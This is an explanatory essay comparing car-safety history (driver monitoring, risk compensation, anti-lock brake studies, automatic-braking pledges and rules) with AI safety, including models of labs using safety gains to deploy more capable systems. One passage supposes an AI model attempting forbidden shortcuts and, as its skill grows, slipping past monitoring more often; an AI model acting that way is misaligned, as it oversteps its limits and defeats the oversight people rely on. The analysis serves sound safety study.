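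Crash counts can't show which maker's system is the most dangerous, because carmakers don't all learn of crashes in the same way. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 of the reports that NHTSA requires after crashes with partial automation, about 85 percent of the total, and no other carmaker filed more than 99. But Tesla's cars usually notify the company of a crash automatically, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum.

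### Can a car keep its driver attentive?

Small experiments suggest that drivers become less attentive as they get used to partial automation. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them. Those with Volvo's lane-centring system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. In a later IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a total of about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually silenced a warning within seconds.

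The usual remedy is a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. IIHS began rating such safeguards in March 2024. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates 11 of the first 14 systems poor, two marginal and one, from Lexus, acceptable. Ford's systems on the Mach-E nearly met the requirements for driver monitoring and met all of those for attention reminders, but still rated poor overall.

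The San Antonio crash exposed two weaknesses in Ford's monitoring. The system gave its first alert after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a brief glance at the road restarted the count. If a half-second glance was enough, a driver could look away for four seconds at a time, or 89 percent of the journey, without an alert. At the San Antonio driver's speed, a car covers about 134 metres in four seconds. The camera system also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight. The NTSB wants Ford to add up short glances away from the road over a longer period. That would address the first weakness, but a camera can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it.

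Designers can also give the driver more to do. Some systems, such as Ford's and Nissan's, stay on when the driver steers a little within the lane, while others, such as Tesla's and General Motors', switch off. IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners about the two kinds. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports that owners of the first kind were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel in stressful situations. People who buy a Nissan may differ from people who buy a Tesla, so the idea is promising but unproven. Removing the supervisor altogether avoids the problem. IIHS reported in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had crash rates 68 percent lower than human drivers.

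Huang's advice to keep people in the loop of AI systems assumes that those people stay attentive. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 people. Much of the work had shifted from producing material to checking what the AI produced, and people who had more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output. The study relies on self-reports and doesn't show how many errors people missed. Someone reviewing a document also has more time than a driver at 75 mph. But a reviewer who approves everything leaves the same record as one who checks carefully and finds nothing wrong, so a company that relies on human review has to test it. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays and counting how many the screeners catch.

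## Does safer equipment lead to riskier use?

Risk compensation occurs when people take more risk because equipment has made an activity safer. For example, a driver who reads messages while the car steers itself loses some of the safety that the steering provides. If people take enough extra risk, the equipment saves no lives overall. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had offset the benefits of the first federal safety standards in this way.

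### Peltzman's argument

Drivers want things besides safety, such as arriving sooner. A padded dashboard makes a crash less harmful to the driver, which reduces the downside of driving fast, and people tend to do more of something when its downside shrinks. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, credits Lester Lave and W. E. Weber with the first version of this idea, in 1970, and Peltzman with developing it more fully.

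Padding doesn't help a pedestrian, so the theory also predicts that riskier driving will shift deaths from occupants to people outside the car. Suppose 100 people die on the roads in a year, 80 in cars and 20 outside them, and new equipment cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a given crash by 20 percent. If people drive as before, deaths fall to 84. If they drive fast enough to have 19 percent more crashes, deaths return to 100, but occupants now account for 76 of them and people outside cars for 24.

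The standards required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brake circuits and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman fitted an equation to death rates from before the standards, using factors such as income, alcohol and the share of young drivers, and used it to predict what later rates would have been without regulation. The actual rates were about the same. His most confident conclusion, quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He was more guarded about the reason, and his *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

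The estimated effect of the standards depends on how the death rate is predicted to have changed without them. If it would have fallen by 2.5 percent a year anyway, it would be 16 percent lower after seven years. If it would have fallen by 1 percent a year, it would be 7 percent lower. Someone who observes a fall of 16 percent would conclude from the first prediction that the standards did nothing, and from the second that they prevented a tenth of deaths. *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) re-examined the main study behind the claim that the standards had saved no lives, and found that the result depended on how the equation was set up. Kahane later estimated that vehicle improvements had cut risk by only 13 percent by 1983, so the effect in the early 1970s was probably too small to find in national totals.

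National totals also can't show whether the cars with new equipment were the ones hitting more pedestrians. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that Peltzman relied on trends in published figures. Robertson's *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used records of 236,000 individual vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. Occupants died less often per mile in cars built to the federal standards. Those cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. Robertson estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths.

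### Taxis with anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes are a better test for compensation than padding because drivers can feel what they do. But people who choose them may differ from people who don't. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl avoided that problem by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. They compared accidents from 1981 to 1983, then studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

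Taxis with and without anti-lock brakes crashed about equally often, though in different ways. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer. They were testing "risk homeostasis", the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory that people aim for a certain level of risk and offset safety measures that don't change the level they aim for. In Wilde's account of the study, observers posing as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes turned more sharply and held their lanes less accurately. Wilde also reports that the company's taxis had 747 accidents in three years, and that those with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share.

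This is good evidence that some drivers changed how they drove, but weaker evidence that they cancelled the whole benefit. An earlier German study had estimated that anti-lock brakes on every car would prevent 10 to 15 percent of serious accidents. Even if the 747 accidents had been divided between two equal groups, chance could easily have produced a difference of that size, so the experiment was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

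*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (Sagberg and colleagues, 1997) studied taxis elsewhere and also found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely.

### Ordinary drivers on ordinary roads

NHTSA looked for the same behaviour among ordinary drivers because compensation might have explained why anti-lock brakes hardly reduced deaths. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) put a laser speed gun and a video camera on overpasses above four Ohio highways. The equipment recorded cars driving away, so drivers couldn't react to it. The researchers then used nearly 10,000 number plates to find out which cars had anti-lock brakes.

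Cars with anti-lock brakes went slightly faster at every site, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A follow-up with instrumented cars also found no sign of riskier driving. NHTSA reported that drivers with anti-lock brakes didn't drive faster, accelerate faster or brake harder than other drivers.

Test-track experiments had produced different results. Mazzae and colleagues describe one with 80 volunteers, in which those who practised emergency stops with anti-lock brakes then drove faster than those with standard brakes. Volunteers who had heard about the brakes but hadn't practised did not drive significantly faster. This effect of practice may explain the conflicting results. In an NHTSA telephone survey, 18 percent of drivers didn't know whether their car had anti-lock brakes, whereas taxi drivers learn how well their cars stop by driving all day. The overpass study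 also measured only speed, in daylight, on divided highways, so it couldn't have detected drivers who followed too closely or took bends faster.

In the British study *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, Broughton and Baughan (2000) found that among drivers with anti-lock brakes, those who knew more about them reported fewer accidents. If knowing about the equipment led drivers to take more risks, those who knew most should have benefited least. Knowing how to use the brakes seems to have mattered more than any temptation to rely on them.

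### Belts, airbags and racing cars

States introduced seat-belt laws at different times, so economists could compare them. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that greater belt use reduced deaths, though by less than NHTSA assumed, and they found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner reported in 1995 that drivers of cars with airbags seemed to drive more aggressively. But most of the cars they studied came from years when airbags were a selling point, and buyers who wanted airbags may already have driven differently.

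Racing removes many of these uncertainties. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used records from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation. Sobel said they could compare "the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather conditions" (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, Insurance Journal, 2007). *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (Building Speed, 2015) adds that drivers do not unhook their harnesses during a race, so the equipment is always in use.

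As NASCAR cars became safer, drivers crashed more often. New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?* reports that a driver's chance of injury still fell, so the extra crashes offset only part of the safety gain. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a later NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk, much as Peltzman had predicted for pedestrians.

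### Where compensation is large

On public roads, compensation by drivers usually reduces a safety gain without cancelling it. Studies of stability control and automatic braking counted crashes in real traffic, so their results already include the effect of any extra risk that drivers took, and both systems still prevented many crashes. Kahane's long-run figures are consistent with this. If drivers had offset all the vehicle improvements made after 1983, his index for everything other than vehicle improvements would have doubled, unless better roads, laws and medicine hid the change. Instead, the index fell slightly. A larger fall might have been expected over three decades, and some compensation may be part of the reason it didn't happen.

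Safer equipment must lead to riskier use in at least some cases. According to a well-known thought experiment, people would drive very carefully if every steering wheel had a spike pointing at the driver's chest. Removing the spike would make each crash less deadly but would also make people drive more recklessly.

Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, reviews James Hedlund's index for judging when to expect compensation. Hedlund asks whether people notice the measure, are affected by it, have a reason to change their behaviour, and are free to do so. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which encourage people to drive faster, with a shatterproof windscreen, which doesn't. Racing drivers meet all four conditions, because a little more speed can win the race.

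Riskier use may also depend on the driver. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* used a year of national data from Israel and found more speeding tickets among cars with certain safety systems. The link held only for cars that also had parking tickets, which suggests that the drivers who responded to safer equipment by speeding were mostly people who already broke rules. But the study compared different cars, so it can't show that the equipment caused the speeding.

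### When safety work leads to less safety

The economist Philip Trammell has modelled how an AI laboratory decides how capable a system to deploy. In his model, a safety improvement could lead the laboratory to deploy a system so much more capable that the overall risk rises, even if the laboratory makes no mistakes.

Other people first do an amount of safety work, $S$. The laboratory then chooses a level of capability, $C$, which can also stand for how widely it deploys the system. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or it doesn't, and the probability of survival is

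$$P = e^{-C/S}$$

More capability lowers this probability and more safety work raises it. Trammell counts a catastrophe as worth 0 to the laboratory and survival as worth $C + k$, where $k$ is the value it places on life without AI. The laboratory therefore maximises

$$U = e^{-C/S}\,(C + k)$$

A small increase in capability raises the value of surviving by a proportion $1/(C+k)$ and lowers the probability of surviving by a proportion $1/S$. The best choice is where the two are equal, at $C = S - k$. If $S$ is no greater than $k$, the laboratory deploys nothing and everyone survives. Above that point,

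$$P = e^{-1 + k/S}$$

If $k$ is positive, this probability falls as safety work increases. If $S$ doubles, extra capability becomes half as dangerous, so the laboratory expands until $C + k$ has also doubled. Since $k$ is fixed, $C$ must more than double, which raises $C/S$, the ratio that determines the risk.

The table sets $k$ at 1. Its last two columns add a limit on capability of 3.

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Survival | Capability with a limit of 3 | Survival with the limit |
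|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.78 |

As the probability of survival falls across the first three rows, the laboratory's own expected value rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89, because the laboratory has more to gain if all goes well. A catastrophe would also affect other people, who might judge differently. Someone who valued life without AI at 3 would want the laboratory to stop at a capability of 1 when $S$ is 4, which gives a survival probability of 0.78 instead of 0.47.

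Overconfidence lowers survival. If the laboratory believes $S$ is 4 when it is really 2, it chooses a capability of 3, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.22.

### Why a limit on capability matters

Once the laboratory reaches the limit, it can no longer respond to further safety work by adding capability, so that work improves the chance of survival. Trammell suggests that flying followed this pattern. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Early safety improvements made flying common enough for many people to die in crashes. Later ones mostly made each flight safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

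Ordinary drivers also have little time left to save by going faster. A 30-kilometre journey takes 18 minutes at 100 km/h, 15 at 120 and about 13 at 140, so even a driver with no fear of crashing has little reason to keep speeding up. A racing driver has much more to gain from the last few kilometres per hour.

More capable AI might keep bringing large gains for much longer, such as by speeding up medical research or replacing more kinds of paid work. If so, a laboratory that had held back because of danger would have a strong reason to use each safety improvement to build more capable systems. Trammell's example is RLHF, which Huang cites as a technology that made AI safer. By making models more reliable, RLHF may also have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

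A reader of Trammell's post objected that safer systems lead a company to take more risks only if it was holding back before. If a company already deploys the most capable system it can build, the reader argued, safety work simply reduces risk. Trammell largely agreed that companies weren't showing much restraint at the time, but thought this could well change as systems became more dangerous. It has changed to some extent. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) said the company was offering its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected customers.

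The assumed formula for survival also matters. With $e^{-C/S}$, safety work makes powerful systems safer as well as modest ones, and so reduces the added risk of choosing a powerful one. Trammell says that, other things being equal, compensation is a reason to prefer work that mainly protects the moderately capable systems companies would have deployed anyway. But the most capable systems may also be the ones that most need safety work.

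### Competition between companies

Trammell considers a laboratory with no rivals. Robert Trager and colleagues model several competing companies, each of which chooses a point on a trade-off curve between safety and performance. According to Modeling Cooperation, which helped turn the model into an interactive web tool, when a safety breakthrough shifts the curve, each company can take the gain as extra performance to get ahead of the others, and together they may use up the whole gain.

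Modeling Cooperation gives four situations in which safety research can still reduce risk:

- Companies are already at the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive.
- The research doesn't scale with performance, so a company can't take the benefit with it to a more powerful system.
- Only the leading company becomes safer.
- The leader is at the performance boundary and a company behind it becomes safer.

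The first has the awkward implication that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because they will already be at the boundary, where they can't become less careful. Fairly careful companies can, and a small improvement may encourage them to. In these cases only the largest improvements are certain to help.

Trammell's formula gives a similar result. $k$ is negative if a laboratory thinks that failing to deploy would be worse than a catastrophe, perhaps because a hated rival would win. At $k = -1$, the probability of survival is 0.14 when $S$ is 1 and 0.29 when $S$ is 4. Although this laboratory is much more dangerous than the careful one, safety work still improves the odds of survival.

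The two models differ on how likely safety research is to backfire. In Trammell's, it backfires whenever the laboratory values life without AI and is far from the limit. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because in its model this requires both a particular rule for deciding who wins and a breakthrough that scales to every level of performance. Both results depend on assumed formulas, and neither model uses data on how AI companies respond to safety improvements.

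### A better-aligned model that carries more risk

Anthropic has described a case that looks like risk compensation. In April 2026 it said that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, but it put the overall risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity, and people gave it more autonomy.

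Anthropic used a comparison to mountain guides to explain how a more careful AI system can cause more harm. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to more remote places. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), who quote the comparison in full in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, call it faulty. They argue that climbers choose their mountain, whereas people who depend on AI are more like passengers on a plane that the AI helps to fly. Their objection is about who agreed to the risk, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's point.

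The comparison combines two separate changes, greater capability and greater exposure. A more capable model can do more damage, or evade more safeguards, on the same task. Exposure increases when people give a model more tasks, wider permissions or less supervision. Suppose an old model tries a forbidden shortcut in 10 of 10,000 tasks, and monitoring stops 9 of the 10. A better-aligned model tries only 5 times in the same tasks, but it is more skilled, and monitoring stops only 4. One shortcut succeeds in each case, so greater capability has offset the benefit of better alignment. At the same rate, four shortcuts succeed if people then give the new model 40,000 tasks.

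Only the increase in exposure could be risk compensation, and only if people gave the model more work because they thought it was safer. They may instead have done so because it was better at the work. The climbers in Anthropic's comparison hire the seasoned guide for skill, which isn't the effect Peltzman described. In its report, Anthropic doesn't say how much of Mythos Preview's extra autonomy came from trust in its alignment and how much from its usefulness.

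### How to measure compensation in AI

Researchers who studied cars recorded speed, braking and following distance as well as crashes. For AI systems, the equivalents would include the permissions people grant, how long a system works without a check, and what share of its actions someone reviews. A company could record these before and after it improves a model's alignment or monitoring. If the company made the model more capable at the same time, it couldn't tell which change people were responding to.

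The Munich experiment suggests a better design. A company could randomly assign teams one of two equally capable versions of a model, one better aligned than the other. If the teams with the safer version gave it wider permissions or reviewed less of its work, that would be compensation. Another group could use the safer version without being told it was safer. Comparing this group with the teams that were told would show whether people respond to the company's assurances or to their own experience, a distinction that mattered for anti-lock brakes.

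An experiment on teams would miss decisions by the company's leaders, such as releasing a more powerful model because a new safeguard has reassured them. To cover those decisions, a company could write down its release conditions before it learns how well the safeguard works, and publish any later changes. Drivers needed time to learn what their brakes could do, and people who supervise AI systems may also relax gradually, so the measurements would have to continue for months or years.

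## What made manufacturers fit safety equipment?

Carmakers knew how to build most safety equipment long before they put it in every car. They eventually did so because of customer demand, ratings published by testers, their own pledges, lawsuits and laws.

### Did safety sell?

In 1961 John Gordon, the president of General Motors, told a safety congress that people who wanted crash-proof cars instead of better drivers were guilty of "defeatism and wishful thinking". *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore* (O'Shea, 2020) reports that the audience applauded enthusiastically. Carmakers also held that safety didn't sell. The usual evidence was that Chevrolet outsold Ford in 1956, when Ford advertised its cars' safety features. Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955, so the 1956 result is weak evidence that safety didn't sell.

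Ralph Nader, then a young lawyer, attacked the industry's position in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). He wrote that carmakers spent 23 cents per car on safety research and about $700 per car on the annual model change, most of it for styling. He also put research spending from all sources at $166 per road death, a quarter of it from the industry. Americans bought roughly 9 million cars a year and 47,700 people died on the roads in 1964, so both estimates put the industry's research spending at about $2 million a year.

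General Motors hired private detectives to follow Nader. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* recounts that the company's president had to apologise before the Senate, and that the publicity sold more copies of Nader's book than any advertising could have. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, less than a year after the book came out. The Chevrolet Corvair was Nader's most famous example but not his best, because federal tests in 1972 found that it handled about as well as comparable cars. But his argument about the industry's priorities didn't depend on one model.

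Third Bit argues that buyers can't demand what they can't judge, and nobody in a showroom can tell how a car's structure will crumple. That explains why customer demand did little to improve door latches and steering columns. Demand was stronger for equipment that buyers had heard of or could enjoy. Driver airbags helped sell cars in the early 1990s, and people who wanted a more relaxing cruise control paid for the radar that automatic braking later used. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that safety now does sell, "at least in some forms".

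### From forcing technology to following it

The 1966 Act allowed the federal government to set safety standards for all new vehicles. A standard has to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, and carmakers can challenge it in court before it takes effect. At first, NHTSA used this power to require equipment that carmakers had no plans to build. According to Mashaw and Harfst, the industry fought hard against this and NHTSA lost badly in court. Judges were much more willing to uphold recalls. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely given up writing standards and was recalling defective cars instead.

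Regulators began issuing standards again around 2000, mostly because Congress ordered them to, but the new ones required equipment that carmakers were already fitting to many of their cars, such as stability control. The industry had little reason to sue over these rules, and Mashaw and Harfst suspect that some of them achieved little, because carmakers might have fitted the equipment to nearly every car anyway. In some years, recalls have covered more vehicles than Americans bought new, but Mashaw and Harfst say recalls have had no demonstrable effect on overall safety.

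Simons and colleagues, by contrast, credit federal requirements with more than two-thirds of the lives that vehicle equipment saved in 2019. The disagreement depends on what carmakers would have done without the law, which nobody can observe. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic braking, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, provides one useful clue. Only about 70 percent of vehicles had stability control and rear-view cameras while the government's ratings merely recommended them. A mandate at that point reaches the remaining 30 percent, probably including many of the cheapest models, which is a real gain but much less than the equipment's whole benefit.

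Mandates are also slow. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules, and that by 2022 the agency had finished six, all late. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

### What ratings can move

Testers can crash cars and publish the results without anyone's permission. The American government started doing this in 1979, according to NHTSA (2025). Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997, and some carmakers complained that the test was so severe that no car could ever earn four stars. Volvo's S40 earned four stars that July. The Rover 100, a 1980 design, got one star, and Rover stopped making it within a year.

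More recently, IIHS replaced its automatic braking test with a harder one. The original test used a car as the target and ran at 12 and 25 mph. The Shop reports that IIHS dropped it at the end of 2022 because every vehicle was getting the top rating. The new test runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. IIHS (2024) rated only one of the first ten small SUVs good and two others acceptable. Ten months later, IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reported good or acceptable ratings for 22 of the latest 30 vehicles. IIHS has since put the share above 77 percent for 2026 models.

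Some of that rise may come from the mix of vehicles, because the first ten were all small SUVs. But carmakers do respond quickly. IIHS found that some had modified a car partway through a model year and earned a better rating.

Carmakers also respond narrowly to crash tests. To do well in an older IIHS test, they strengthened the car's structure but often improved airbags and belts only in the front seats, where the test measured injuries. IIHS reports that in newer vehicles, belted adults now face a higher risk of fatal injury in the back than in the front. IIHS responded in 2022 by updating the test to cover the back seat.

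Pedestrians are a harder case, because they don't choose the car that hits them. NHTSA doubted in its 2024 rule that its experience with ratings would carry over to equipment for "someone other than a vehicle occupant". Euro NCAP's early record supports that doubt. Euro NCAP at first rated pedestrian protection separately, and many cars with five stars for occupants earned one or two for pedestrians. In 2009 it merged the scores, so that a carmaker could no longer get the top rating while neglecting people outside the car. IIHS has tested pedestrian braking since 2019 and takes some credit for how common the equipment has become. The American government has moved more slowly. NHTSA (2025) planned to add pedestrian protection to its ratings from model year 2026, but then decided to give no credit that year for fronts that injure pedestrians less.

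### Lawsuits

Until the late 1960s, American courts often held that carmakers didn't have to design for crashes, because crashing was not a car's intended use. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court rejected that view. A Corvair's steering column had struck the driver's head in a head-on collision, and the court ruled that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect people in foreseeable crashes. *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) cites a 1981 article claiming that such cases forced the industry to make safer cars during the 1970s.

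It is hard to say how much safety equipment manufacturers fitted because of lawsuits. A federal standard had required energy-absorbing steering columns since January 1968, two months before the ruling. But manufacturers can be sued over faults that no regulator has thought of, and they can be penalised even when a car meets every standard. Fodouop describes federal rules as a minimum and says the threat of lawsuits closes some of the gap between that minimum and the best achievable safety.

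The economist Steven Shavell, whose framework Fodouop applies, argued that the threat of lawsuits works well when companies know more about the risk than regulators do, can afford to pay for the harm and expect victims to sue, and when trials cost less than regulation. Ordinary car crashes mostly meet these conditions, because there is an obvious victim, a wrecked car to examine and a company that can pay. Fodouop thinks automated driving meets them less well, because a regulator with the car's recorded data could reconstruct a crash better than a jury can.

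### Automatic braking under a pledge, a test and a law

Automatic emergency braking is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, since a pledge, a rating and a mandate have all targeted it within about ten years. The comparison is imperfect because the three overlapped.

| | What the car has to do | Pedestrians | How new vehicles do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 pledge | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Not covered | All 20 carmakers met the target |
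| IIHS test since 2024 | Avoid or greatly soften crashes at up to 43 mph | Separate test | More than 77% of 2026 models rated good or acceptable |
| Federal rule of 2024 | Avoid all contact at up to 62 mph | By day and in the dark | One tested vehicle passed, according to the industry |

In March 2016, IIHS (2016) announced that 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the American market had pledged to make automatic braking standard on virtually all new cars by September 2022. According to Associated Press' *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (2016), NHTSA estimated that this would happen three years sooner than it could through a formal rule, and IIHS expected those three years to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the pledge required so little that it would save few if any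 lives.

Carmakers kept their pledge to fit automatic braking. About 90 percent of new light vehicles had it in 2022, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that Stellantis had met the last target, for heavy pickups and vans. The target was 95 percent of a company's whole range, so a company could have left many of its heaviest vehicles without automatic braking, but Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan fitted it to all of theirs.

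Ditlow was right that the promised standard was low. A car that slows from 25 mph to 15 before impact hits with 36 percent of its original energy, but one that slows by the same 10 mph from 62 hits with 70 percent, and most fatal crashes happen above 25 mph. But he was too pessimistic about the equipment. PARTS found that the systems carmakers installed prevented about two-fifths of the rear-end crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, so carmakers must have fitted better systems than they had promised, perhaps partly because of the ratings.

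In 2021 Congress ordered a federal rule requiring automatic emergency braking, and NHTSA issued it in April 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. A car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, although in the fastest tests the driver is also braking. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for another vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. Carmakers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at a cost of $354 million. With roughly 15.5 million new vehicles, that is about $18 per vehicle for software, plus about $90 for an extra radar on one vehicle in twenty.

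On NHTSA's figures, the rule costs at most $680,000 per life saved (counting prevented injuries as an equivalent number of lives), while the Department of Transportation values a life at $11.6 million. Even if NHTSA had underestimated the cost tenfold, the rule would still be worth having. So the dispute was mostly about whether carmakers could comply.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, called the no-contact requirement in the federal automatic emergency braking rule "practically impossible with available technology" and sued in January 2025 (*Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). It asked for something like the European standard, which accepts a milder crash where the car can't avoid one. The court put the case on hold the next month so that the new administration could review the rule (Harris, Cheatum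 and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). This history closely fits Mashaw and Harfst's account, since carmakers had volunteered for a standard they could already meet but sued over one that would force them to improve.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In 2024 NHTSA had called the technology "mature enough to require", but its current head, Jonathan Morrison, said that it "has not progressed as much as expected". IIHS reports rapid progress, but on a different test. Carmakers improved fastest at the speeds that were being rated, and the IIHS test goes up to 43 mph, while the federal rule goes up to 62. A car needs about twice as much road to stop from the higher speed. IIHS also gives credit when a car brakes enough to make a crash less severe, and the federal rule doesn't.

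Safety groups opposed the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls it unnecessary and says it is confounding that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a robotaxi can carry sensors that would be hard to justify on the cheapest family car. The group's stronger argument is that the 2024 rule gave carmakers more than five years to comply, and almost three of those years were still left.

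The European Union required automatic braking on newly approved models from July 2022 and on all new cars two years later. Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule, But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023) notes that European regulators also had to consider cyclists, whom the American rule leaves out of its tests. The mandate may not have given Europe much advantage over the United States in preventing rear-end crashes, since the American pledge had put some form of the equipment in about 90 percent of new vehicles by then. But it set a legal minimum for protecting pedestrians and cyclists years earlier. The American rule is stricter but does not yet apply to any car on sale.

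### Caution has a cost too

Rules can also cause deaths by being slow or too strict. In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that Congress made this mistake in 2017, when two bills to speed up driverless cars failed. They point to more than 278,000 road deaths from 2018 to 2024 and write of an "invisible graveyard" of people bolder policy could have saved. They apply the same reasoning to AI. They count over 1,500 pending AI proposals and want Congress to stop states from regulating AI development.

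Frazier and Thierer accept that opponents of the bills didn't cause all those deaths, but the number is still misleading. The first driverless taxi service open to the general public started in one American city in late 2020. Even if such cars had taken over 1 percent of all driving from 2018 and never killed anyone, they would have saved about 400 lives a year, or 1 percent of the total. Saving that many lives would still be worthwhile, and NHTSA expects its braking rule to save about as many.

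The principle is sound, and it applies equally to delaying a safety rule. NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved covers the lifetime of one year's production of vehicles, so a two-year delay could mean around 700 more deaths if carmakers left their systems as they are until 2031. The true figure is probably lower, since many models will improve before then. But a delay might also prevent crashes, if carmakers would otherwise meet the 2029 deadline with systems that brake for shadows. NHTSA has asked for data on that risk, so it evidently doesn't yet know how large it is. Fodouop points out that standards for automated cars can cause deaths by being too strict as well as too lax.

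### The forces acting on AI companies

Customers push AI companies towards some kinds of safety. A business that lets a model run its accounts wants one that doesn't invent figures or delete files, and it can switch suppliers if it gets one that does. This is safety in Huang's sense, where the system does what its user expects. But a car buyer sits inside the car, whereas many of the people AI might harm are, like pedestrians, not the customers. A filter that stops a model from helping to design a weapon protects strangers, while the customer mostly notices that it occasionally blocks a harmless request. Demand may even push a company to loosen such a filter.

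The nearest equivalents of the braking pledge are the safety frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These set out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it will require before releasing a model. They can be quite demanding, but each company writes its own and can revise it. Although the carmakers' pledge was undemanding, it set a deadline and a common test, and two outside bodies tracked the companies' progress.

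Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed something closer to a joint pledge. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that they want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The braking pledge is only a partly encouraging precedent. It asked carmakers to add a fairly cheap feature that their customers liked, whereas Altman and Brockman would be asking companies to hold back the capabilities they compete on, and a company that broke the agreement could gain a great deal. Such an agreement would need much better verification than a carmaker's filing to a government docket.

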